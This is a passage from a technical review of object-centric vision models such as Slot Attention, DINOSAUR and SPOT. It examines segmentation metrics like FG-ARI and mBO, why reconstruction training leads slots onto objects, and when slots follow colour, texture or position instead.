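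The convention depends on the code, so comparing scores requires checking the implementation. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026), another paper on video, includes a simulated failure in which one slot covers everything. It reports an FG-ARI of 1.000 for this case and an average overlap of 0.147. It also reports an ARI of 0.857 with the background included, which can't have come from the formula above. The formula gives exactly 0 there, because the labels then contain at least two groups and the prediction only one.

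### Scores based on overlap

The main alternatives to ARI start from IoU and therefore include the background. In mean best overlap (mBO), as Seitzer and colleagues define it, each reference object gets the predicted mask that overlaps it best, and the score is the average of these IoUs. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) also averages over objects, but matches masks to objects one to one, so that no mask can serve two objects. In the example, the two scores differ only when one mask covers both objects:

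| Grouping of two 8-pixel objects | FG-ARI | mBO | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own slot each, exact outlines | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One object halved | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both objects in one slot, no background | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Own slot each, plus 24 background pixels each | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When both objects share a slot, its mask has an IoU of 8/16 with each. mBO can match the same mask to both objects, so the average is 0.50. mIoU matches the mask to only one object and leaves the other unmatched.

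Segmentation covering is an older score from image segmentation research. Like mBO, it finds the best IoU for each reference region, but it weights each region by its size. If the best IoU is 0.9 for a 100-pixel object and 0.2 for a 10-pixel object, covering is (90 + 2)/110, about 0.84, while mBO is 0.55. Errors on large regions therefore lower covering the most, whereas a badly outlined spoon lowers mBO as much as an equally badly outlined table. Some papers use an unweighted version, mean segmentation covering, which is calculated the same way as mBO.

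If the average includes only objects, a model can split the background into many pieces without lowering any of these scores. A loose outline does lower them, and in the table above it lowers them at least as much as merging the two objects does.

For photographs, the class-level mBO that Bock and colleagues report has an instance-level counterpart, which counts each person in a crowd as a separate object. A slot that covers the whole crowd scores well at class level but badly at instance level, so comparing the two scores shows whether a model tends to group objects of the same class or separate them.

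Published descriptions of mBO differ. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) averages over the predicted masks instead of the reference objects, and *SlotMatch* (2025) also starts from the predicted masks. *FORLA* (2025) describes a one-to-one matching, which would make mBO the same as mIoU. With one object halved, averaging over the three predicted masks gives (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.67, instead of 0.75, and an object that every mask misses wouldn't lower the score. Some of these differences may only be loose wording, since papers often reuse evaluation code. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), for example, takes its code from an earlier paper, and its description of mBO matches the usual definition.

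### Rectangles that nearly match a trained model

Seitzer and colleagues included a trivial baseline in which they divided each image into a regular pattern of rectangular blocks, regardless of its content, and scored the blocks as if they were a model's masks. Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison in *SPOT*. They cut each image into columns and then divided the columns into blocks, with as many blocks in total as the models have slots. On Pascal VOC they also scored a single mask covering the whole image. The table gives some of the results as instance-level mBO. MOVi-C consists of synthetic scenes with three to ten realistic scanned objects on detailed backgrounds.

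| Collection | Masks | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | One mask over the whole image | 49.9 | 19.1 |
| Pascal VOC | 6 blocks | 13.9 | 24.7 |
| Pascal VOC | Slot Attention, trained on pixels | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| Pascal VOC | DINOSAUR | 24.8 | 44.0 |
| Pascal VOC | SPOT | 19.9 | 48.3 |
| COCO | 7 blocks | 22.7 | 16.8 |
| COCO | Slot Attention, trained on pixels | 21.4 | 17.2 |
| COCO | DINOSAUR | 34.3 | 32.3 |
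| MOVi-C | 11 blocks | 42.7 | 19.5 |
| MOVi-C | Slot Attention, trained on pixels | 43.8 | 26.2 |
| MOVi-C | DINOSAUR, MLP decoder | 68.6 | 39.1 |

On Pascal, one mask over the whole image has about twice the FG-ARI of the best learned model in the comparison. This is because, under the usual convention, a single mask scores 1 on every image with one labelled object and 0 on every image with more. If the code averages over images, the mask's score of 49.9 means that about half of the test images contain one labelled object. This fits Seitzer and colleagues' remark that many Pascal images contain only a single large object.

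It also helps explain why the learned models score so low. On those images, a model gets 0 if even one pixel of the object falls into a second slot, which is hard to avoid with six slots and coarse masks. So a low FG-ARI on Pascal doesn't mean the masks are close to random. Overlap gives a more sensible ranking there, with the single mask last and SPOT well ahead of the blocks.

The blocks do well on MOVi-C for a different reason, which is that much of their score comes from different objects being in different places. If an image has four small objects, one in each quarter, a grid of four blocks separates them perfectly and has an FG-ARI of 1, whatever the objects are. If each object fills a tenth of its quarter, the IoU is only 0.1. In most scenes the block boundaries will cut through some objects, so the separation won't be perfect.

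The 1.1-point gap in FG-ARI between the blocks and Slot Attention on MOVi-C is therefore very little evidence that the model has found objects. Overlap does separate them there, with 19.5 for the blocks and 26.2 for Slot Attention. On both collections of photographs, the blocks are about level with Slot Attention on overlap and slightly ahead on FG-ARI, so neither score is a reason to prefer the trained model. The blocks are a more useful zero point than the chance level in the ARI formula, because shuffling scatters a slot's pixels across the image, and slot models don't produce masks like that.

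### A higher score with worse masks

Kakogeorgiou and colleagues use the single-mask result to argue that FG-ARI is unreliable, and they support this with two versions of their own model, the standard one with a transformer decoder and another with an MLP decoder. On COCO, the MLP version has the higher FG-ARI, 42.5 against 37.8, but its masks look clearly worse in the photographs they show. It breaks up a bear, a horse and a dog into several pieces and groups a horse and its rider incorrectly.

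These two scores come from different kinds of mask. The 42.5 is for decoder masks, and the 37.8 is for the standard version's attention masks. Comparing decoder masks with decoder masks makes the gap slightly larger:

| SPOT version and masks | FG-ARI | mBO, instances | mBO, classes | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer decoder, attention masks | 37.8 | 33.7 | 43.1 | 31.8 |
| Transformer decoder, decoder masks | 36.6 | 34.7 | 44.3 | 32.7 |
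| MLP decoder, decoder masks | 42.5 | 28.4 | 32.4 | 27.0 |

All three overlap scores agree with the pictures, and only FG-ARI is higher for the MLP version. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues conclude that researchers should rely more on mBO and mIoU.

The printed examples don't explain the higher FG-ARI, however. If the bear is the only labelled object in its photograph, a model that splits it gets an FG-ARI of 0 for that image and a model that keeps it whole gets 1, so the score agrees with the picture. The MLP version must gain its advantage on other photographs, most likely those with several objects of the same kind.

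The class-level scores are consistent with this. For the transformer's decoder masks, mBO rises by 9.6 points when all members of a class count as one region, compared with 4.0 points for the MLP version. We would expect this difference if the transformer version often puts several people or several sheep into one slot, and Kakogeorgiou and colleagues note that SPOT tends to group by class. A merger wrongly joins four times as many pairs as a split wrongly separates, so FG-ARI can be higher for a model that cuts some sheep in half than for one that groups the flock together.

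Seitzer and colleagues had already found the same pattern for DINOSAUR's two decoders, but they interpreted it differently. They write that the MLP decoder separates individual objects better on photographs, and that its higher ARI reflects this. Both interpretations can be right, because a model can be better at separating neighbouring objects but worse at outlining each one.

### Telling splits from mergers

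A middling ARI doesn't show whether a model splits objects or merges them. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, therefore break it into two scores. Adjusted Rand precision starts from the pairs of pixels that share a slot and measures how many of them share an object. Adjusted Rand recall starts from the pairs that share an object and measures how many share a slot. With the same symbols and the same correction for chance,

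$$\mathrm{ARP} = \frac{S - AB/T}{B - AB/T}, \qquad \mathrm{ARR} = \frac{S - AB/T}{A - AB/T}.$$

For the halved object, precision is 21.33/21.33, or 1.00, because no slot contains pixels from two objects. Recall is 21.33/37.33, or 0.57. ARI is the harmonic mean of the two, which comes to 0.73 as before.

Three objects of 8 pixels each show why this helps:

| Grouping of three 8-pixel objects | Precision | Recall | ARI |
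|---|---|---|---|
| Every object halved | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Two objects merged, the third separate | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The ARI scores are nearly the same, although the errors are opposite. The mask picture for a single image would show the difference, but ARI averaged over thousands of images would not.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the two scores to Slot Attention on CLEVR, using 225 combinations of training and test slot numbers, with three random seeds for each. The scenes need about eleven slots, ten for the objects and one for the background. When the models trained with far more, precision stayed high while recall fell, so the extra slots were splitting objects, for instance by taking different sides of a cube. With far too few, both scores fell, so the models were merging some objects and splitting others. Changing the number of slots after training fixed neither problem.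 Reconstruction quality correlated much more strongly with precision (0.88) than with ARI (0.45), so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that objects have stayed whole.

Precision and recall are swapped in the code printed with the paper, relative to their definitions, so testing the code on a halved object first is a useful check. When all the objects share one slot, recall is 0/0, and its value again depends on a convention. Zimmermann and colleagues compute both scores only on the foreground, so a mask that covers an object and 24 background pixels still has perfect precision and recall.

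### Reasons to keep FG-ARI

Overlap scores such as mBO depend both on whether a slot has the right object and on how closely the mask follows its outline. Suppose one model puts 6 of an object's 8 pixels in one slot and 2 in another, with no background pixels in either. Another model keeps all 8 pixels in one slot but includes 8 background pixels. The best overlap is 0.75 for the first model and 0.50 for the second, so mBO favours the model that split the object, even though the second model's looser mask is better for counting objects.

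Seitzer and colleagues found something similar on MOVi-C. DINOSAUR had a higher mBO with the transformer decoder than with the MLP decoder (42.4 against 35.0), but a lower FG-ARI (55.7 against 66.0). When they inspected the masks, they saw that the transformer version had tighter outlines and a cleaner background but used its spare slots to split objects. The lower FG-ARI reflected this splitting, which would not have been clear from mBO alone.

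Overlap also depends on how fine the masks are. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues found that SPOT's mBO was highest for objects filling between 20 and 80 per cent of the image and fell as objects got smaller. They expected this because the grid of image patches is coarse. A small object can therefore have a poor overlap score even if it has a slot to itself.

*SlotMatch* reasonably uses FG-ARI to measure whether the model finds the objects and mBO to measure how precise the masks are. The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. In *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024), DINOSAUR generally had a lower mBO than SPOT and SlotDiffusion (a slot model with a diffusion decoder) but a higher FG-ARI.

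### What papers report now

Papers still report FG-ARI despite the criticism, but usually with other metrics. *TSA* and *SlotMatch* report it with mBO, while Bock and colleagues add mIoU and refer readers to the concerns about FG-ARI. *Dual-State Slot Attention* reports ordinary ARI, FG-ARI, mBO and mIoU, and gives the two overlap scores, mBO and mIoU, more weight where they disagree with the ARI scores. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) warns that FG-ARI may favour either splitting or merging. The worked examples show how it can do both. In an image with one object, splitting that object ruins the score, but in an image with several objects of equal size, merging two of them lowers the score more than splitting one.

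ARI can still mislead when it includes the background, because the background is often the largest region and then dominates the count of pixel pairs. *xMOD* reports both ARI over all pixels and F1 at an IoU of 0.5. F1 combines the share of predicted masks that match an object with the share of objects that the model finds. On the driving collection TRI-PD, an earlier model called DIOD had the highest all-pixel ARI of the five systems (66.1) but the lowest F1 (30.6). The version of xMOD that combines images with 3D data had a slightly lower ARI (64.8) but a higher F1 (42.5).

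For video, a paper may compute the score for each frame or for the whole clip at once. Suppose two 8-pixel objects have perfect masks in each of two frames, but their slots swap between the frames. Each frame has an FG-ARI of 1, but the whole clip has an FG-ARI of about −0.03. *TSA* and *Dual-State Slot Attention* use the whole clip, which makes sense for tracking but makes their scores not comparable with those for still images.

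Some papers report FG-ARI mainly so that readers can compare it with older results. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) calls the score unreliable but includes it, and reports the best Pascal score in its comparison, 25.6. In the SPOT appendix, a single mask over the whole image scores 49.9, almost twice as high. That baseline should apply here too, because both papers give the same figures for Slot Attention, DINOSAUR and SPOT.

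## Why would training to reconstruct an image put one object in each slot?

The loss that trains Slot Attention compares the model's copy of an image with the original, pixel by pixel, and has no term for objects. A copy built from vertical stripes gets the same loss as an equally accurate copy built from whole objects, and one of the Tetrominoes runs did end up with stripes. If slots usually end up on objects, something else about the model must make that division easier to reach than the others, and the usual explanation is compression.

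### The compression argument

A slot has room for only a short description, and a single weak decoder, with the same weights for every slot, turns each description into a picture. In *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose*, Singh, Deng and Ahn (2021) explain that the spatial broadcast decoder, which computes a colour from a slot and a pair of coordinates, at first produces colours that are constant or change linearly across the image. It produces more complicated patterns only after further training, so early on it can draw a region of one colour well but not a region of several colours.

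The paper's example is a greyscale image of a white ball (pixel value 1.0) and a grey ball (0.5). If each ball has its own slot, the decoder only has to output one value per slot, the same at every coordinate. If one slot holds both balls, the decoder has to switch from 1.0 to 0.5 somewhere between them, and change where it switches whenever the balls move.

We can quantify this by imagining an extreme decoder that can output only one flat value per slot, with masks that assign each pixel to a single slot. The balls are the same size, and we measure the error only on their pixels.

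| Division of the two balls | Best flat values | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both balls in one slot | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Left halves in one slot, right halves in another | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| One ball in each slot | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0 |
| White ball halved between two slots, grey ball in a third | 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 | 0 |

A second slot lowers the error only if the division between slots follows the balls. But the last row has no error either, so the error does not penalise a model with spare slots for splitting a ball. If both balls were white, putting them in one slot would not add any colour error either. The decoder also has to draw the mask, though, and one compact outline is probably easier to draw than two distant ones, which is some reason to keep two white balls in separate slots. The argument therefore explains only why unlike things end up in different slots, which often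 amounts to one object per slot in scenes of plain, differently coloured shapes.

Competition between slots is not enough to divide the image among them. The softmax makes the slots share the weight at each patch, but it would allow one slot to get the most weight at every patch. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), a paper on training robots by imitation, argues instead that the softmax ties every patch to one slot only, which would prevent any slot from covering the entire picture. In one of the paper's own examples, one of the seven slots takes 122 of the 196 patches, most of them showing the table. If anything stops that slot from taking the other 74, it is the slot's limited capacity and the limits of the network that uses the slots afterwards.

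Burgess and colleagues tested whether dividing an image by object lowers the error. They took MONet's component network, which encodes and redraws one region at a time, and supplied the masks instead of letting the model learn them. The images showed a room with one to three objects. One version of the network received a single mask covering the whole image. A second received the correct masks for the floor, the sky, two stretches of wall and the objects. A third received masks that were correct for a different, randomly chosen scene.

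The network with the correct masks reconstructed the images much better than the one with a single mask, which blurred objects and sometimes left one out. Masks from the wrong scene, which split the image into seven badly placed regions, gave the worst results, so the benefit comes from dividing the scene in the right places. Burgess and colleagues attribute it to reuse, because walls and objects share a lot of structure and a network of fixed size uses its weights better when it draws them one at a time. The experiment didn't include a division by colour alone, so it shows only that dividing the scene by object beats the two alternatives, not that it is the best division.

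### Widening the bottleneck

If limited capacity keeps objects in separate slots, then giving each slot more capacity and a better decoder should let objects merge. Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020) tested this in *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models* using GENESIS, a model in which one set of variational autoencoders generates the masks and another generates the appearance of each component. They varied the size of the code that describes a component's appearance. They tried codes of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 numbers in the original model, which generates appearance with a spatial broadcast decoder, and codes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers in a modified model with a stronger encoder and decoder. They trained each version on three collections of synthetic images with three random seeds, for a total of 90 models.

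The original model divided the images into components at every code size, and its segmentation got slightly worse only when the code was very small. The stronger version divided the images only within a narrow range of small codes. Above that range, it consistently used a single component to cover the whole image, though its reconstructions could still be good.

To see why, Engelcke and colleagues trained the appearance network alone, which amounts to running the model with only one component. They recorded whether it could reach a target error of 0.5655 within 500,000 training steps. These are some of the results for Multi-dSprites:

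| Numbers in the code | Spatial broadcast decoder | Stronger decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5885 | 0.6008 |
| 4 | 0.5763 | 0.5753 |
| 16 | 0.5697 | 0.5660 |
| 32 | 0.5676 | target reached after 79,000 steps |
| 256 | 0.5674 | target reached after 8,000 steps |

The spatial broadcast decoder never reaches the target alone, and enlarging the code beyond 32 numbers hardly helps. The decoder's structure is the bottleneck, so GENESIS has to use several components however large the code is. With the stronger decoder, code size is the bottleneck. Once the code is large enough for one component to draw the whole scene, training no longer pushes the model to divide it. Engelcke and colleagues say only that the two ranges "somewhat" correlate, and the match is indeed loose.

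Singh and colleagues made a similar change to Slot Attention, replacing its spatial broadcast decoder with a powerful convolutional one. Slots then captured several objects each, and in some cases a single slot captured the entire scene. They show this in pictures and give no scores, so we don't know how often it happened. Still, GENESIS and Slot Attention are different models, and both failed in the same way when their decoders improved. This makes the bottleneck explanation fairly convincing for decoders that draw each slot separately.

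The argument about the two balls doesn't apply directly to transformer decoders, because they don't draw one picture per slot. The attention maps of SLATE, which has a powerful transformer decoder, still fall on separate objects. Singh and colleagues, who proposed SLATE, conclude that a transformer removes the trade-off between drawing detail and separating objects. It is less clear why the slots separate here, and separation isn't guaranteed. DINOSAUR's transformer decoder, for example, used only one or two slots for images of 784 patches.

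A bottleneck isn't necessary for grouping in general either. Löwe and colleagues built a model without slots that uses the phase of complex-valued activations to mark which pixels belong to each object. Changing the size of its bottleneck had relatively little effect.

### Better copies with worse grouping

The collapsed GENESIS models show that a model can reconstruct an image well without grouping anything. Löwe and colleagues trained Slot Attention eight times, changing only the random seed, on small greyscale images of two simple shapes against a background whose brightness varied randomly from image to image. The runs that failed to group even reconstructed the images better than the runs that succeeded.

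Four runs separated the shapes perfectly, with a foreground ARI of 1.00. The other four largely failed, with an average of 0.21. The mean squared reconstruction error was about 0.000015 for the successful runs and 44 per cent lower, at 0.0000085, for the failed ones. With four runs in each group and standard errors of 0.0000036 and 0.0000017, this difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the failed runs reconstructed the images worse. Someone choosing the best of the eight runs by reconstruction error would probably have chosen a failed one.

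Löwe and colleagues suspect that the failing runs used the alpha mask to mix shades of grey, but they did not test this. Their explanation would fit the example of the two balls, where the flat decoder could draw the grey ball only by giving it its own slot. If masks can mix shades, the grey ball no longer needs its own slot.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. In Singh and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, Slot Attention had a mean squared error of 723 and SLATE had 1,048. But in their published examples where hair and background have similar colours, Slot Attention mostly put both in one slot, while SLATE separated them. SLATE learns to predict image tokens instead of pixel values, so it was unlikely to have the lowest pixel error.

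The number of slots also affects the error. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (2024) reports that models trained with eleven slots on synthetic MOVi-C10 scenes reconstructed better when given more slots at test time. Smaller pieces are easier to reconstruct, whether or not they are objects. This agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that reconstruction quality correlates much more with pure slots than with whole objects.

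### A theorem about when slots must match objects

According to the compression argument, separate objects are easier to draw, but this doesn't mean that a model must separate them. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) derives conditions under which it must. The paper assumes that a function $f$, the generator, renders each image from $K$ true slots $z_1, \dots, z_K$. Each true slot is a list of $M$ numbers giving the properties of one object. The model receives only the images and has to recover the true slots.

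The first condition is compositionality, which means that no pixel depends on more than one object. Write $I_k$ for the set of pixels that change when the properties of object $k$ change slightly:

$$I_k(z) = \left\{ n : \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}(z) \neq 0 \right\}.$$

The generator is compositional if, in every scene, $I_j$ and $I_k$ share no pixels for any two different objects $j$ and $k$. The sets can change from scene to scene as the objects move.

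Compositionality alone would allow one true slot to contain two things that people would call separate objects. The second condition, irreducibility, rules this out by requiring the parts of an object to share information. Let $J_P$ be the table of derivatives for a set of pixels $P$, with one row per pixel and one column per property. Its rank is the number of independent quantities that determine how those pixels change. The generator is irreducible if, however we divide an object's pixels into two sets $P$ and $Q$,

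$$\operatorname{rank} J_{P\cup Q} < \operatorname{rank} J_P + \operatorname{rank} J_Q.$$

Four numbers describe a grey disc on a black background, two for its position, one for its size and one for its brightness. The left and right halves of the disc each depend on all four. Each half has rank 4, for a total of 8, but the whole disc also has rank 4 because the halves share the same four numbers. Two separate discs have rank 4 each and rank 8 together, so they share no numbers. Under the rank test, a single disc therefore counts as one object and a pair of discs as two.

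The theorem assumes a generator with both properties that is also smooth and invertible. It then considers a model whose encoder is smooth and invertible and whose decoder, the encoder's exact inverse, is compositional too. In such a model each slot $\hat z_j$ matches exactly one true slot,

$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k),$$

where $h_k$ is an invertible function. The slot holds everything about one object and nothing about any other. Brady and colleagues call this slot identifiability, and it is a much stronger claim than a well-placed mask.

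The proof shows that each slot must represent one object by counting how many numbers a slot would need otherwise. Suppose a model has two slots of four numbers each, and an image contains two discs with four properties each. If slot 1 drew disc A and the left half of disc B, those pixels would depend on all eight properties, but slot 1 holds only four numbers. If slot 2 held the rest, both slots would affect the same pixels, and the decoder would no longer be compositional. Drawing both left halves from one slot and both right halves from the other also fails, because each slot would need eight numbers.

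The theorem doesn't require objects to appear independently. A coffee cup makes a table more likely, but the two can still be separate objects because the test depends on how the image is drawn, not on how often things appear together.

Brady and colleagues also restate the result as a training objective. They define a contrast that is zero only if each pixel depends on at most one slot:

$$C = \sum_n \sum_{j<k} \left\| \frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_j} \right\| \left\| \frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_k} \right\|.$$

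A pixel adds to this contrast only if two slots affect it, and the amount it adds is the product of their effects. If the reconstruction error and the contrast are exactly zero, the guarantee holds. Reconstruction error covers only invertibility, and Brady and colleagues note that no object-centric method explicitly optimises compositionality. Any compositionality in the models must therefore come from their design.

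Among 180 small models trained on artificial data that met the conditions, those with low error and low contrast recovered the true slots, while those with high contrast did worse. When Slot Attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder were trained on images of two to four coloured shapes, slots also tended to match objects better where error and contrast were both lower. None of these image models was trained to optimise the contrast. Doing so would take a lot of computation, because the contrast already contains derivatives and training would have to differentiate it again.

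### Where the assumptions break

Real images often violate compositionality. The colour of a pixel on a shiny table depends on both the table and whatever it reflects, and a pixel seen through a glass depends on both the glass and what is behind it. Where one object partly hides another, the pixels along the border depend on both. Brady and colleagues acknowledge these cases. They also note that swapping the contents of two true slots usually leaves the image unchanged, so the generator isn't strictly invertible, but they expect that the theory can accommodate this.

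Trained models break the assumptions too, most importantly because their slots have too many numbers. The proof needs the model's slots to have exactly as many numbers as the true ones, but in the experiment with coloured shapes, five properties described each object and each slot had 16 numbers. If the slots in the disc example had eight numbers each, slot 1 could hold and draw both discs, which the capacity argument had ruled out. Brady and colleagues suggest that even successful models may store information about several objects in one slot, and that the decoder doesn't use the extra information.

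The usual decoder is also never exactly compositional, because its softmax gives every slot a nonzero weight at every pixel, so every slot affects every pixel at least slightly. If a white slot and a black slot each have half the weight at a pixel, a small change in the white slot's raw mask value changes the pixel by 0.25 times that amount. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the factor drops to about 0.01. Clean colours in a blended map are therefore also reasonable evidence that the decoder is nearly compositional.

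The theorem and the compression argument can even imply different groupings. If a ball is white on one side and grey on the other, the two sides share a position and a size, so they are one object by the irreducibility criterion. But a decoder that draws flat colours best would draw them more easily from two slots. If the model has spare slots and capacity, the theorem does not rule out that split.

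### Theory since 2023

*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) extended the guarantee, under further assumptions, to combinations of objects that were absent from training. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) relaxed the rule that objects must not affect the same pixel. Their principle is that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, a cylinder may reflect in a cube if the reflection is a simpler interaction than those within the cube. The 2023 theorem becomes the special case with no interaction between objects. They also proved results for two further levels of complexity.

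The paper states that minimising reconstruction error alone is not enough unless the model's slots have the same total size as the true ones. Since the true size is unknown for real images, the paper replaces the fixed size limit with a penalty on how much information the slots carry. A second penalty discourages the decoder from using several slots for one pixel. Both penalties are added to a general transformer autoencoder without Slot Attention or a spatial broadcast decoder.

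Both scores are based on how strongly each slot affects each pixel of the output. The first is an ARI for the resulting grouping of pixels, and the second is higher when each pixel depends mainly on one slot. All scores are out of 100. Sprites images contain two to four flat shapes on a black background.

| Encoder and decoder | Sprites: grouping | Sprites: one slot per pixel | CLEVR6: grouping | CLEVR6: one slot per pixel |
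|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, spatial broadcast | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, transformer | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformers, no penalty | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformers, interaction penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformers, capacity penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformers, both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

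Most of the improvement comes from the capacity penalty. This is good evidence for the compression argument because the model lacks the usual built-in weaknesses. Adding the interaction penalty improves the results slightly more, but using it alone lowers both averages on CLEVR6, where the results also varied widely between runs.

The row without penalties matters most for reading pictures. Its grouping score on CLEVR6 is 92.7, only about four points below the standard model's, even though each pixel depends on several slots. Brady and colleagues found that on Sprites this kind of model spreads single objects over multiple slots. A map that colours each pixel by its most influential slot could still look like a good segmentation.

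Reconstruction may not account for all of the grouping. Joy and colleagues found that a grouping step with no learned parts nearly matched full Slot Attention on pretrained features. They treat the slots as particles that repeated attention updates move towards clusters. The compression argument matters most for models that learn their features from scratch.

A row of masks on objects is evidence that the slot size, the decoder and the number of slots happened to suit the images, but not that the model has a general ability to find objects that would remain if any of these settings changed. GENESIS showed that a larger code and a better decoder were enough to stop the slots from dividing up the image. Papers that vary these settings and report the grouping for every seed give much better reason to expect the masks to match objects in new images. Low reconstruction error can't replace these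 tests, because slots that merge, split or mix objects can all reconstruct the image very well.

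## When do slots follow colour, texture or position instead of objects?

Slot Attention groups image locations by the similarity of their feature vectors, which describe each location's position and the colours and edges around it. In a scene of plain shapes in different colours, each object has one colour, no internal pattern and one place, so a picture with one object per slot would look the same whichever cue the slots followed. To find out which cue they follow, an experimenter needs scenes in which different cues would produce different groupings.

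### Weighing appearance against position

Slot Attention resembles k-means, so a small k-means problem shows how the cues can conflict. The problem is to divide a strip of four patches, each black (0) or white (1), between two slots. The best division has the smallest total error, where each patch's error is the squared difference between its brightness and its slot's mean brightness, plus $w$ times the squared distance between its position and its slot's mean position. The weight $w$ sets how much position counts.

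In the first strip, two objects cover two patches each and have the same pattern of one black and one white patch. In the second, a black object covers three patches and a white object covers the fourth.

| Division of the four patches | Cost for two patterned objects (0, 1, 0, 1) | Cost for a wide and a small plain object (0, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 / 3 and 4 | 1 + w | 0.5 + w |
| 1 and 3 / 2 and 4 | 4w | 0.5 + 4w |
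| 1, 2 and 3 / 4 | 0.67 + 2w | 2w |

The correct division of the patterned objects scores best only if $w$ is above 1/3. Below that, one slot takes both black patches and the other takes both white ones. For the plain objects, the correct division scores best only if $w$ is below 1/2. Above that, one patch of the wide object goes to the other slot, so that the two slots cover equal areas. A weight of 0.4 divides both strips correctly, but if the black object is five patches wide, the limit for the plain strip drops from 1/2 to 1/9, and no single weight works for both strips.

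Slot Attention can do better than this because it learns its features. An encoder that gives similar vectors to all patches of a patterned object would remove the conflict. If the encoder hasn't learned to do this, we should expect slots either to join scattered pieces that look alike or to cut through objects at arbitrary places.

A model still needs position information to separate identical objects, since two identical red cubes differ only in where they are. When Locatello and colleagues removed the position encoding from the image features, the ARI fell significantly. The property-prediction model, which has the encoding, appeared to handle identical objects well, including two that partly overlapped.

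### Colour

Locatello and colleagues ran two tests of whether Slot Attention can separate objects without colour. The first used the greyscale version of CLEVR6. The ARI was 98.5, compared with 98.8 in colour, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.3 in both cases, so Slot Attention can separate objects in these scenes without hue.

Greyscale images still contain a lot of information about colour. The usual conversion turns pure red into a grey of 76 out of 255, pure green into 150 and pure blue into 29, so objects of different colours generally differ in brightness. The rendered solids also keep their shading and highlights.

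The second, harsher test uses a version of Multi-dSprites in which every shape is white and the background is black. Slot Attention scored 69.4, about the same as the models IODINE (64.8) and R-NEM (68.5). It scored 91.3 on the coloured version, but with six slots instead of four, so the missing colour may not explain the whole drop.

Some of the drop is unavoidable. If a white heart partly covers a white square, the image has no edge between them, and the shared pixels are labelled as part of whichever shape is in front. No model could reliably tell from the image which shape that is. A score of 69.4 may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it looks, but nobody has reported what that is.

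Locatello and colleagues conclude that the model can separate objects "based on shape cues only". But the model also has position information, which is enough to separate two white shapes that don't touch.

In both tests, the model learned from images without colour, so the results show that Slot Attention can work without hue, but not that it ignores hue when it is present. A model trained on coloured scenes might rely on colour almost entirely. One could check this by training a model on ordinary CLEVR images and testing it on cubes painted half red and half blue. If the slots followed colour, the border between two slots would run through the middle of each cube.

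Slots don't always follow colour, even when it would separate the objects correctly. Zhang and colleagues show a Multi-dSprites example in which ordinary Slot Attention puts a pink ellipse and a blue ellipse in one slot and splits a purple heart between two. Grouping by colour would have separated all three shapes.

### Texture

Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht published ClevrTex in 2021 to test models on textured objects. Its rendered scenes resemble CLEVR's, with up to ten objects, but the surfaces have varied textures. Zhang and colleagues trained Slot Attention and two of their own variants on it, using eleven slots and 64-by-64-pixel images. One variant was SA-MESH, and the other repeated the normalisations without the sharpening step.

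| Model on ClevrTex | FG-ARI | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 52.8 ± 14.9 | 26.3 ± 14.9 |
| Repeated normalisation | 70.8 ± 5.8 | 35.3 ± 4.4 |
| SA-MESH | 79.0 ± 2.6 | 43.2 ± 4.0 |

Slot Attention's 52.8 is far below its 98.8 on CLEVR6. These images also have more objects and a lower resolution, so texture isn't the only difference. The scores had a spread of about 15 points over five runs, so the random seed made a large difference to how well the model separated the objects.

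In the ClevrTex examples that Zhang and colleagues print, ordinary Slot Attention commonly divides textured scenes by position rather than by texture. Each slot then covers one region of the image, whatever objects are in it.

The compression argument offers a likely explanation. Suppose again that a decoder can paint only one flat value per slot, and that the scene has two balls covered in a fine pattern of black (0) and white (1) squares. The best value for each ball is 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. If the left halves of both balls share one slot and the right halves share another, the best value and the error are the same. Lowering the error would require putting the black squares in one slot and the white ones in the other, but a weak decoder can't draw such intricate masks. Training therefore doesn't favour whole balls over these mixed regions. A real decoder can paint more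 than a flat value, and real textures differ in average colour, so some preference for objects remains, but it should be weaker than in plain scenes.

### Position

Slots can follow position even when there is no texture. In one of Locatello and colleagues' five Tetrominoes runs, the slots divided the image into stripes, and the reported average of 99.5 leaves that run out. They don't give its score, but if it had been 25, the average over all five runs would have been 84.6.

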